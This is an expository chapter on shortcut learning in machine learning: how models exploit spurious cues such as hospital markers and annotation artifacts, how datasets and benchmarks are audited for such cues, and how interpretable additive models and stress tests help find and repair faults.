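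At the second hospital, the missing marker subtracts 2.20 from every patient's total. The classifier gives people with diseased-looking lungs a 39% chance of disease and everyone else 2%, so it labels every patient healthy. The scores still reflect the evidence from the lungs, and lowering the cut-off from 50% to 20% would restore 85% accuracy. The hospital would need labelled cases of its own to discover this.

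Adding the two logarithms assumes that the cues are independent once the label is known, which holds here because the lung reading is equally accurate in every group. In a real hospital, patients with markers would probably be sicker and have clearer signs in their lungs, so the sum would count some evidence twice. If the lung reading were right more than 90% of the time, the classifier would follow it over the marker. If it were always right, the marker would add nothing, though real networks sometimes rely on a cue they do not need.

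### Why neural networks use cues they do not need

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied this problem with tasks that should be easy, such as telling cows from camels when most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. They assumed that the animal's shape always determines the label and that the mix of shapes stays the same after training. They also assumed that the background takes only two values and is independent of shape once the label is known, and that the classifier receives shape and background as separate inputs. Their proofs cover linear classifiers, which add up weighted inputs. Even under these conditions, training can put weight on the background for two reasons.

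One reason is geometric. Training a linear classifier for long enough tends towards the max-margin solution, which gets every example right by a set margin using the smallest possible weights. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that fitting more images requires larger weights, though they did not explain why. It is therefore cheaper to let the background handle the typical animals and to use shape mainly for the exceptions, such as cows on sand. Let W be the size of the weights needed to fit every example by shape, and V the size needed to fit only the exceptions. The weight b on the background then satisfies

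1 − 2√(V/W) ≤ b ≤ W/V − 1

If V is 4% of W, b is at least 0.6. Moving a cow from grass to sand then reduces the margin by at least 1.2, which is enough to make the classifier label the cow a camel if the margin was only 1. As the exceptions increase, V approaches W and the upper limit falls to zero.

The other reason is statistical and arises because training has to stop at some point. If a proportion p of the animals have the usual background, the first training step pushes up the background's weight in proportion to 2p − 1. Later steps could undo this, but their corrections are tiny because the classifier already gets most examples right. The background's influence relative to shape shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, so training for a million steps instead of a thousand only halves it. The upper limit on that influence is also proportional to ln(p/(1 − p)). When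 p is 0.9, this logarithm is 2.20, the same as the marker's log-odds.

To separate the two effects, the researchers took images in which a cue agreed with the label exactly half the time and duplicated those where it agreed until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Copies do not change the geometry, because a classifier that fits an image also fits its duplicates. Neural networks trained on the unbalanced set still relied more on the cue than those trained on the original set, both for handwritten digits and for small photographs. The statistical effect therefore extends beyond linear classifiers, but Nagarajan and colleagues expect harder tasks to have further causes of failure.

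A network may also ignore a good cue because another is simpler. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a cue's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that cue alone. In one experiment, they stacked handwritten zeros with photographs of cars, and handwritten ones with photographs of trucks. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy, but networks trained on the stacked images used only the digits. Randomly swapping the photographs did not change these networks' output, whereas randomly swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance.

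In another of their experiments, networks relied on a simple cue that allowed 95% accuracy and ignored several complex cues that each allowed 100%. The same kind of network reached 100% when the simple cue was removed. Simplicity can therefore outweigh predictive power, contrary to what the log-odds calculation would predict.

This evidence comes from artificial data. Shah and colleagues' proof covers networks with one hidden layer on one constructed data set, and they hypothesize that spurious features tend to be simple. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, say earlier work used such data because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature. A metal marker is probably simpler than the signs of pneumonia, but there is no standard way to measure the simplicity of either in a real X-ray.

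An auditor should also count the training examples that contradict each cue. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* that pre-trained models resisted misleading cues by generalising from a few such counterexamples. When counterexamples were scarce, the models did as badly as models trained from scratch. The first hospital has 100 counterexamples among its 1,000 X-rays.

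### Scoring the recorded attributes

Many data sets include extra information about each example, such as a patient's age or the date of a scan. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a method that ranks these attributes by the risk that a model will use them as shortcuts. It scores each attribute on utility, which is how much the attribute reveals about the label, and detectability, which is how well a model can recover the attribute from the input. An attribute is a serious risk only if both scores are high, since a model has to detect an attribute to use it.

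Utility is the mutual information between attribute A and label Y:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the two-hospital example, the diagnosis starts with one bit of uncertainty, and knowing about the marker leaves 0.47 bits, so the marker's utility is 0.53. The lung reading's utility is 0.39. G-AUDIT also corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which matters little with 1,000 X-rays and two categories.

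To measure detectability, the auditor trains a separate model to predict the attribute from the input. The auditor splits the data into several parts and holds out each in turn, so every prediction is for an example the model has not trained on. Mutual information then measures how well the predictions match the recorded attribute values.

When the condition being diagnosed affects the image, a model could predict the marker quite well just by recognising diseased lungs, since 90% of diseased patients have one. Drenkow and colleagues therefore train separate detectors for each label, so that recognising the disease no longer helps. They skip this step when the inputs cause the label, as when a patient's condition affects whether they die, because separating patients by outcome could then create new associations.

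They applied the method to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin lesion images, using malignant or benign as the label and excluding images with missing attributes.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
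| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

An audit limited to age, sex and skin colour would have missed the three highest-ranked attributes. An image's dimensions have no medical connection with cancer, but they can indicate the type of camera or the clinic. The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions before the audit, so the detector must have picked up other traces of the original format.

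In a balanced data set, a two-valued attribute that matched the label 63% of the time would have a utility of about 0.05. To measure how much harm such a weak cue could do, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial one, such as a watermark, and varied how often it agreed with the label. They then tested the trained models on images where the cue always indicated the wrong label. When the cue's utility was similar to those of the top three attributes, AUC fell by about 0.2. This is an approximate worst case, because real cues are harder to detect than the watermark and their correlation with the label seldom reverses completely.

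A domain expert still has to judge whether a cue is legitimate, as age is for skin cancer. One attribute can also be a proxy for another. In a set of medical notes that Drenkow and colleagues audited for stigmatising language, clinical specialty had higher utility than race or sex on two of three tasks. But all the gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black, so a model that relied on specialty could still treat patients differently by sex or race.

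Some evidence that the scores identify real risks comes from an earlier version of the method. *Data AUDIT* (2023) compared that version's results with hundreds of trained models and reports that the method reliably identified planted artefacts almost invisible to people. Drenkow and colleagues also used 34,386 intensive-care records to check whether an attribute's detectability matched how easily they could recover it from the internal activity of a model trained to predict death. The rank correlations between the two were 0.75 to 0.92, depending on the type of detector. Many of the most detectable attributes recorded that a measurement was missing, which could reflect a hospital's routine for ordering tests.

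### Removing the real evidence

Unlike G-AUDIT, a partial-input test doesn't need a record of the cue. The auditor removes the part of each input that should determine the answer and trains a model on the rest. If the model still does well, the remaining part contains clues to the label. At the first hospital, an auditor could black out the lungs in every X-ray, and a model trained on what was left would reach 90% by using the marker.

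Researchers used this test on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. To create the data, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled about 67% correctly in SNLI and 53% in MultiNLI, two widely used data sets. Guessing should get about a third right, since the workers wrote the three kinds in equal numbers.

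The classifier could do this because the workers had writing habits. Negating a sentence is an easy way to contradict it, so words such as "nobody" and "never" became signs of contradiction. The same problem occurs in specialist data. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021) reports that a hypothesis-only classifier scored 62.6 on pairs of clinical sentences, compared with 33.3 for always choosing one label.

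*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues in three data sets for which language models wrote the hypotheses. A classifier trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on those of the other models than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' hypotheses contain some of the same clues. SNLI is still in use. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again found that a hypothesis-only model trained on it was most confident about contradictions, and that its main clues were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

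### Answering questions about missing images

Developers use sets of test questions called benchmarks to measure how well models answer questions about images. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave leading models of late 2025 the questions without the images and did not tell them that anything was missing. Across six benchmarks, three of them medical, four models kept on average 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with images.

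These percentages overstate how much the text reveals, because they include lucky guesses. One of the medical benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions. On it, a model that was right 80% of the time with images and guessed at random without them would keep 62.5% of its accuracy, even if the questions contained no clues.

The training version of the test gives stronger evidence. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it outperformed every leading image model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The original language model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers. The wording of the questions and answer options must therefore contain strong clues, so a high score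 on this benchmark is poor evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

The wording of the test also affects the result. Earlier auditors often told the model that the image was missing and asked it to guess. When Asadi and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tested. On one of them, MMMU-Pro, it did better without the warning in 23 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 2. Telling a model to guess can therefore lead an auditor to underestimate how well it can answer without the images. The researchers suggest that the model reasons differently when it assumes an image is present, but they did not examine its internal workings.

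They then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without an image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. The middle column is calculated from their counts of correct answers.

| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | With images, remaining questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |
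| MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 68.2% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 72.8% |

*Mirage* states that every model's accuracy without images was greater than the improvement from adding them. These counts do not support that for Gemini-3-Pro on MicroVQA or MedXpertQA-MM, where adding images raised the model's accuracy by more than it had scored without them.

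The cleaned benchmarks are also hard to interpret. MicroVQA questions have up to five options. If three models guessed independently among five, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, so cleaning would remove about half the benchmark even if it contained no clues. Many of the remaining questions have wording that points to a wrong answer, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues advise using the cleaned scores only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning.

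### Misleading data in language-model training

An audit may find a misleading cue without showing whether it is strong enough to do harm. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, tested this by planting misleading patterns in either 10% or 90% of the training examples. They used Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and three methods of post-training, the stage that teaches a language model to give useful answers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer the better answer in each pair, and KTO uses answers individually marked as good or bad.

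The table gives the average accuracy of the three models on ordinary test questions, first with 10% and then with 90% of the training data affected. It omits two instruction-following tasks on which most models scored at or near zero.

| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: good answers contain "the", "number" or "in" | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
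| Arithmetic: correct answers all lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Questions on a document: good answers contain a set word | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
| Questions on a document: good answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Questions on a document: answers come from the last 70% of the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
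| Questions on a document: the good answer is always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Instructions: good answers use a three-word vocabulary | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |

The kind of pattern mattered more than its frequency. Requiring a common word or a date reduced accuracy only slightly, even at a frequency of 90%, probably because a model can add one and still answer correctly. "No answer" replaces the correct answer, and accuracy under SFT fell by more than three-quarters when this pattern became common. Accuracy alone cannot show whether the models had learned to insert unnecessary dates.

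Shuieh and colleagues conclude that no method was best in every case. The preference methods did better at arithmetic and SFT did better on documents, although SFT also had the largest drops there. DPO's results changed least, by no more than three percentage points on any task, but that may not mean it is more robust. The SFT runs used a learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, nearly seven times DPO's, so DPO may have changed the models less. The study also had no condition with clean data, so it did not measure how much harm the first 10% did.

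### What a data audit can miss

An attribute audit cannot score a cue that nobody recorded. For example, doctors sometimes photograph a worrying lesion beside a ruler, but the attributes audited for ISIC 2019 did not include rulers. Someone would have to label the images for rulers before G-AUDIT could assess that risk. A partial-input test might detect the ruler without those labels, but it would not show that the ruler caused a high score. It would also miss cues in the part of the input that the auditor removes, such as the lighting on the lesion, and cues that depend on both parts. For instance, a hypothesis-only model cannot use word overlap between the hypothesis and the premise.

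Even a recorded attribute can make a model fail without predicting the label. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs using mostly bluish images and a few greenish ones, with no correlation between tint and animal. When they made every test image greenish, accuracy fell by at least 20%. They traced the failure to a subtle relationship between the label and the difference between two colour channels. An audit of tint alone would have put tint's utility at about zero.

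Audits can also flag cues that the trained model does not use. In Shah and colleagues' stacked images, the digit and the photograph both predict the label well and are easy to detect, so G-AUDIT should rank both highly, yet the networks did not use the photographs. The check on the intensive-care records does not show whether a model uses a cue either, because a model can represent an attribute without relying on it. If engineers reweight the data to weaken every flagged cue, they may spend effort on harmless ones and discard useful evidence. To find out which cues the trained model uses, they have to change each one in the input and see whether the prediction changes.

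## Deciding whether to use a model that can be read and edited

Some models, called interpretable, let a person read the effect of each input directly and change it if it is wrong. Nobody has to alter the inputs to find out which cues matter. The usual objection is that these models predict less well. The best-known example of people accepting that loss is a hospital project from the 1990s, but later work on the same patients suggests that much of the loss was avoidable.

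### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set, the networks reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which gives each input a weight and adds up the results. On a second data set, the gap was only about 0.02.

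The project also tried a program that learned if–then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but anyone could read its rules, and one rule was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls asking the project's doctors about this rule. They regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals usually admitted them, often straight to intensive care. This worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

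The rule was therefore true of patients who got the usual care, but the hospitals wanted predictions to help decide who would get it. A model that followed the rule might lead them to send people with asthma home. As with the health-cost algorithm, the label was a poor proxy, because it recorded deaths under existing treatment while the decision depended on the risk of death without admission. The error would have improved the model's score on a held-out test, because the test patients had received the same treatment.

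The team decided not to use the neural networks on patients and chose logistic regression. It too had learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing one negative weight to zero or a positive value. They could probably have corrected how a network handled asthma too, for example by retraining it without asthmatic patients, but they worried about patterns nobody had noticed. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy made pneumonia safer. Caruana and colleagues are certain that the networks had learned the asthma pattern, since a less accurate method had found it in the data, but they report no direct test.

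### Reading the curves

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second data set, which covers 14,199 patients, with a generalised additive model. Logistic regression gives each input a single weight, so the risk score can only rise or fall steadily as the input increases. An additive model replaces the weight with a curve. Theirs also included some pairwise terms, which makes it a GA2M:

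log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Each x_j is one of 46 recorded features, such as age or temperature, and f_j is its curve. The number β₀ sets the baseline risk. Each f_ij covers two features whose effects depend on each other, and a person can read it as a heat map. Training fits the single curves first, then ranks all 1,035 pairs by how well they account for the remaining errors. The pneumonia model includes ten of these pairs.

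A baseline of −2.2 means a 10% chance of death. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, which raises the chance to 14% if every other term is zero. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one more point, which raises the chance to at least about 30%. Anyone can trace a prediction this way, because the sum is the model's entire calculation.

The researchers compared the AUC of several methods on the pneumonia data and on a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Two of the methods, random forests and LogitBoost, combine many decision trees and are opaque.

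| Model | Pneumonia deaths | 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, single curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The table doesn't include a neural network, but the earlier networks scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on the pneumonia data, which would put them roughly level with the GA2M.

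The asthma pattern appeared again, and so did others that researchers on the 1990s project had feared might exist but had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death, probably for the same reason. Caruana's 2017 account adds heart disease to the list.

Some curves revealed faults in the records. The heart rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The records listed a rate of zero for 91% of patients, apparently because staff entered zero when they considered the rate normal. The age curve jumped at 67 and 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and changes in insurance, and the second might reflect how doctors treat very old patients, or chance. The curves cannot confirm these explanations, because they describe correlations and would change if someone retrained the model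 with a related feature added or removed.

### Editing one term

An expert can repair the asthma term by deleting it or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one leaves the average risk score unchanged. The other curves also stay the same, which gives the expert the local control that opaque models lack.

The log-odds sum in the two-hospital example was an additive model with one term for the marker and one for the lungs. Deleting the marker term turns it into the lung model without retraining. Accuracy at the first hospital then falls by five points, so a held-out test there would make the repair look like a mistake.

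In the slides *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana recommends letting a model become as biased as it can and then editing it, rather than removing a suspect feature before training. Suppose the first hospital also recorded each patient's ward. If engineers removed the marker and retrained, the model could put weight on the ward where most of the markers were, and the fault would remain. With both features present, the marker should take more of the weight, and someone can then delete it from the model. This works less well when two features are so closely related that training divides the effect between them. For example, an editor who corrects asthma but leaves wheezing alone may repair only part of the fault.

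The data also cannot be used to determine the correct height for the redrawn asthma curve. Hospitals treated nearly all patients with asthma as high-risk, so there are few records of what happens to them without that treatment, and the editor has to rely on medical judgement.

Whether to edit the model depends on its use. An insurer that wants to predict deaths under normal care, so that it can set aside enough money, should keep the asthma term because it makes the forecasts more accurate. The slides describe the original model as correct for actuarial use but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

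Reading every curve also becomes impractical as models grow. The readmission model had more than 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues instead looked at predictions for individual patients and sorted the terms by how much each added to the patient's risk. One patient with a 93% predicted chance of readmission had already made 40 inpatient visits. Sorting makes a single prediction easy to check, but a harmful term that affects only a few patients could go unnoticed until someone looks at a prediction for one of them.

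### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Many organisations keep an opaque model and compute explanations of its predictions. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that for decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment they should use an interpretable model from the start. She reasons that an explanation which always matched the opaque model could replace it, and that one which matches it 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases.

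Her argument depends on the claim that complex and simple methods often perform about equally well when the inputs are meaningful, structured data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Interpretable results helped her team find errors in the data and build better features, which improved accuracy more than any change of algorithm did. The organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring competition asked entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it, but an additive model performed just as well.

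Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. A program called CORELS learned three rules from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Their error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If staff mistyped 1% of entries, 73% of COMPAS forms would contain at least one error.

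The comparison is a strong argument against paying for COMPAS, but it is weaker evidence about opaque machine-learning models. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if the company disclosed it. She also cites studies that compared learned models directly and found little difference in how well they predicted reoffending.

CORELS finds its rules by minimising

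share of training examples misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to correct at least 1% of the examples to be included. Finding the best list is a hard search problem, although CORELS solved it for the Florida data in under a minute. Rudin accepts that interpretable models often take more computation and expertise to build, but considers this a small burden compared with the harm from a flawed decision.

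Rudin uses the Rashomon set, the set of all models whose accuracy is close to the best, to explain why accurate simple models should exist in so many fields. A limited amount of data usually cannot distinguish between many different models. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes one that a person can read. Rudin presents this as a hypothesis. Similar accuracy from very different algorithms is a sign that the set is large. Where one kind of model clearly beats the others, the argument gives no reason to expect a readable model that is equally accurate.

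She proposes two rules for high-stakes uses. One would forbid an opaque model wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker one would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurately interpretable methods do the same job. The second rule seems useful even to someone who doubts her general claim, because it requires people to measure the accuracy gap rather than assume it.

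### Images, language and complicated interactions

An additive model fails when the answer depends on many inputs together. Suppose a machine is faulty whenever an odd number of its three switches are on, and every combination is equally common. Knowing the positions of one or two switches doesn't help predict the fault, so even a GA2M would do no better than chance. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy on data dominated by such high-order interactions but remain competitive on tables of data, particularly small ones.

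Images and text are mostly of this kind. One pixel's brightness is almost no evidence of pneumonia, and a doctor couldn't interpret a curve showing its effect. A word's meaning depends on its sentence, and sometimes on text several pages earlier. In the two-hospital example, an additive model could have corrected for the marker only if someone had first turned each X-ray into two named inputs, and reading the lungs to produce one of them requires a neural network.

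Rudin concedes that the choice of algorithm matters for images and speech, but thinks networks can still be partly interpretable. She describes one that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as a typical sparrow's head, and adding up the similarities. Networks of this kind were about as accurate as the ones they were built from. A hospital marker might show up among the comparison images, where a radiologist could spot it. But Zech and colleagues found that the hospital that took an X-ray can be identified from most regions of the image, so a comparison between two patches of lung could depend on the hospital's equipment without looking suspicious.

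### Recent comparisons on tables of data

Caruana writes in his slides that the trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility is "no longer true for tabular data". He recommends the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an open-source version of the additive models used for pneumonia, and bases his claim partly on comparisons with XGBoost, a popular method that combines decision trees. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) supports the claim for XGBoost. On regression tasks, in which a model predicts a number, the EBM had the best average rank of the interpretable models and outranked XGBoost, but a gap remained between the interpretable models and other opaque ones.

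The choice of interpretable method matters too. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 methods on 216 real data sets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a mathematical formula, did best at predicting numbers. For yes-or-no predictions, no method was consistently ahead, and a data set's properties were little help in choosing one. A developer who tries only one interpretable method and gets poor results may therefore blame interpretability when the problem is that method. The study did not include opaque models, so it doesn't measure the gap in accuracy between them and interpretable ones.

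XGBoost is also no longer the strongest alternative to compare against. In *TabArena* (2025), a continually updated benchmark, the leading entries were neural networks and other tree-based methods. By September 2026, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported that one version of its model ranked first on all 51 data sets combined and on each of four subsets. TabPFN-3.5 is a tabular foundation model, which means that its developers trained it in advance on a large number of tables, often artificial ones (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, *TabAbax*, 2026). Given a new task, such a model takes the labelled examples as part of its input and makes predictions without adjusting any parameters. This saves a great deal of work, but it leaves even less to edit because the model has no parameters specific to the task.

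These results weaken the claim that interpretable models match the best opaque ones on tabular data, but they don't show how much accuracy a given user would lose. TabArena ranks methods by Elo, a chess rating system based on how often one competitor beats another. A method that won every comparison by a tiny margin would have a very high rating, even though the difference might be too small for a hospital to notice.

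### Medicine without explanations

Some writers on medical ethics reject the demand for interpretability when it reduces accuracy. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still unclear why lithium stabilises mood. Persuasive theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until trials proved them wrong. These writers argue that trust in a tool should depend on careful tests of how well it does a specific job, and that choosing a less accurate tool means more missed diagnoses.

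The same argument leads to a different interpretation of the asthma case. Every patient's outcome depended on treatment, so the data could not support predictions of what would happen without treatment, for people with asthma or anyone else. Correcting the terms that look odd may give people false confidence in the rest. A readable curve can also lead people to mistake a correlation for a cause.

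This is a good reason not to treat editing as a cure for a badly chosen label, but a less convincing reason to do without interpretability, because the doctors questioned the label only after somebody read the rule. Testing accuracy on past patients would not have exposed the problem. A trial in which the model decided admissions might have, but possibly through the deaths of asthmatic patients. Drug trials run similar risks, which is why researchers look for known dangers before starting one.

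Other replies take a middle position. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks explanations. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* responds to criticism like Rudin's by arguing that even approximate explanations can make doctors more accurate when they work with an opaque system.

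### Whether people notice the mistakes

A readable model prevents harm only if someone notices what is wrong with it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a model with either two or eight features. Some could see the model's weights, and others saw only its prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference between the groups had to come from how the model was presented.

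People who saw the two-feature model's weights were best at guessing its predictions, but they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Following them more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate on average than its users on ordinary apartments.

To test whether people could catch a serious error, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced the apartment far too high. In the first experiment, people who could see the model's weights corrected this error less than people who could not. The result was the same in the second experiment, where the prices were scaled down to typical American levels.

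In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. The researchers suspected that the displayed weights had distracted people from the odd layout. They tested this in the fourth experiment by warning some participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the warning, people who saw the weights again did worse than those who did not. With it, they corrected the model more, and the two groups did not differ significantly.

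These results fit the explanation that too much information made people miss the problem, though other details of the display may have contributed. The participants were members of the public using one simple model, and doctors who know their subject might do better. The task also differed from debugging, since participants judged one apartment at a time and could not change the weights. Although visible weights hindered participants in setting a price, they helped the researchers find a fault in the model. The researchers designed the misleading apartment after reading the weights and noticing that the model overvalued bathrooms, which they remark would have been harder with a black box.

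### Making the choice

A developer can start by training several interpretable models and a strong opaque one on the same data, then comparing their accuracy on new cases, group by group. If the opaque model is only negligibly more accurate, there is little reason to accept its opacity. If it is much more accurate, it may have captured an interaction between features that the interpretable models lack. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* uses a tabular foundation model to find such interactions and adds them to an additive model. This narrows the accuracy gap, although a term that combines several features is harder to read than the curve for a single feature.

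The comparison is only worthwhile if the inputs mean something to a person, such as age or temperature, rather than pixels. A table can be as unreadable as pixels if its columns are the outputs of another neural network, because the curves then describe quantities that nobody understands.

Any remaining gap in performance has to be weighed against the harm from a fault that nobody finds. Suppose an opaque model would make correct predictions for 5 more patients in every 1,000, but a hidden fault would cause 50 errors. If all errors are equally serious, the opaque model is better on average only if it raises the chance of such a fault by less than 10 percentage points. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely, but the calculation explains why the 1990s team could reasonably give up 0.02 of AUC when lives were at stake, and why a company recommending films might not. The decision is harder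 when the gap is larger, such as the 0.09 on the team's other data set.

Finally, someone has to read the model and have the authority to change it. In the pneumonia project, a computer scientist noticed the rule and doctors explained it. Without both kinds of expertise, an interpretable model may go into use with visible faults. The people who use its predictions every day may need something different, such as a warning about unusual cases or a chance to record their own judgement before seeing the prediction. A hospital that needs an opaque model can still train an additive one on its patient records and show doctors the curves, since both models may have learned the same misleading patterns.

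## Testing a trained model on groups, new sites and altered inputs

Someone who suspects that a model relies on a particular cue can test this without reading its parameters. They can measure accuracy separately for cases with and without the cue, try the model at a site where the cue works differently, or change the cue in an input and see whether the answer changes. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls these evaluations stress tests, because they use inputs chosen to probe behaviour that a held-out test does not cover.

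### Accuracy within groups

Doctors often choose a cancer drug based on a biomarker, such as a mutation in a particular gene, which a laboratory has to test for separately. Developers have trained models to predict biomarkers from microscope images of the tumour, which would be faster and cheaper than a laboratory test. In 2026, researchers at the University of Warwick and elsewhere published a large test of such models in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, titled *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*. The test used data from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer.

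The suspect cues were other features of the same tumours. For example, mutations in the BRAF gene often occur with microsatellite instability (MSI), a pattern of uncorrected errors in repetitive stretches of DNA. A model that recognises tissue with MSI could predict BRAF mutations well without detecting any effect of BRAF itself. The researchers therefore tested models on tumours that shared a suspect cue, such as only those with MSI or only high-grade breast cancers, whose cells look most abnormal. Accuracy fell substantially, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*. The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026) reports similar falls when the researchers grouped patients by their tumours' total number of mutations.

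In the two-hospital example, the result of this test depends on the measure used. The marker model is right about 450 of the 500 patients with markers and 450 of the 500 without, so its accuracy is 90% in both sets, and a tester who compared only accuracy would conclude that the marker made no difference. AUC exposes the fault. The model gives everyone with a marker the same score, so its AUC among those patients is 0.5, the same as guessing, compared with 0.9 for all patients together. Splitting each set by diagnosis also exposes the fault, because the model is always wrong in two of the resulting groups.

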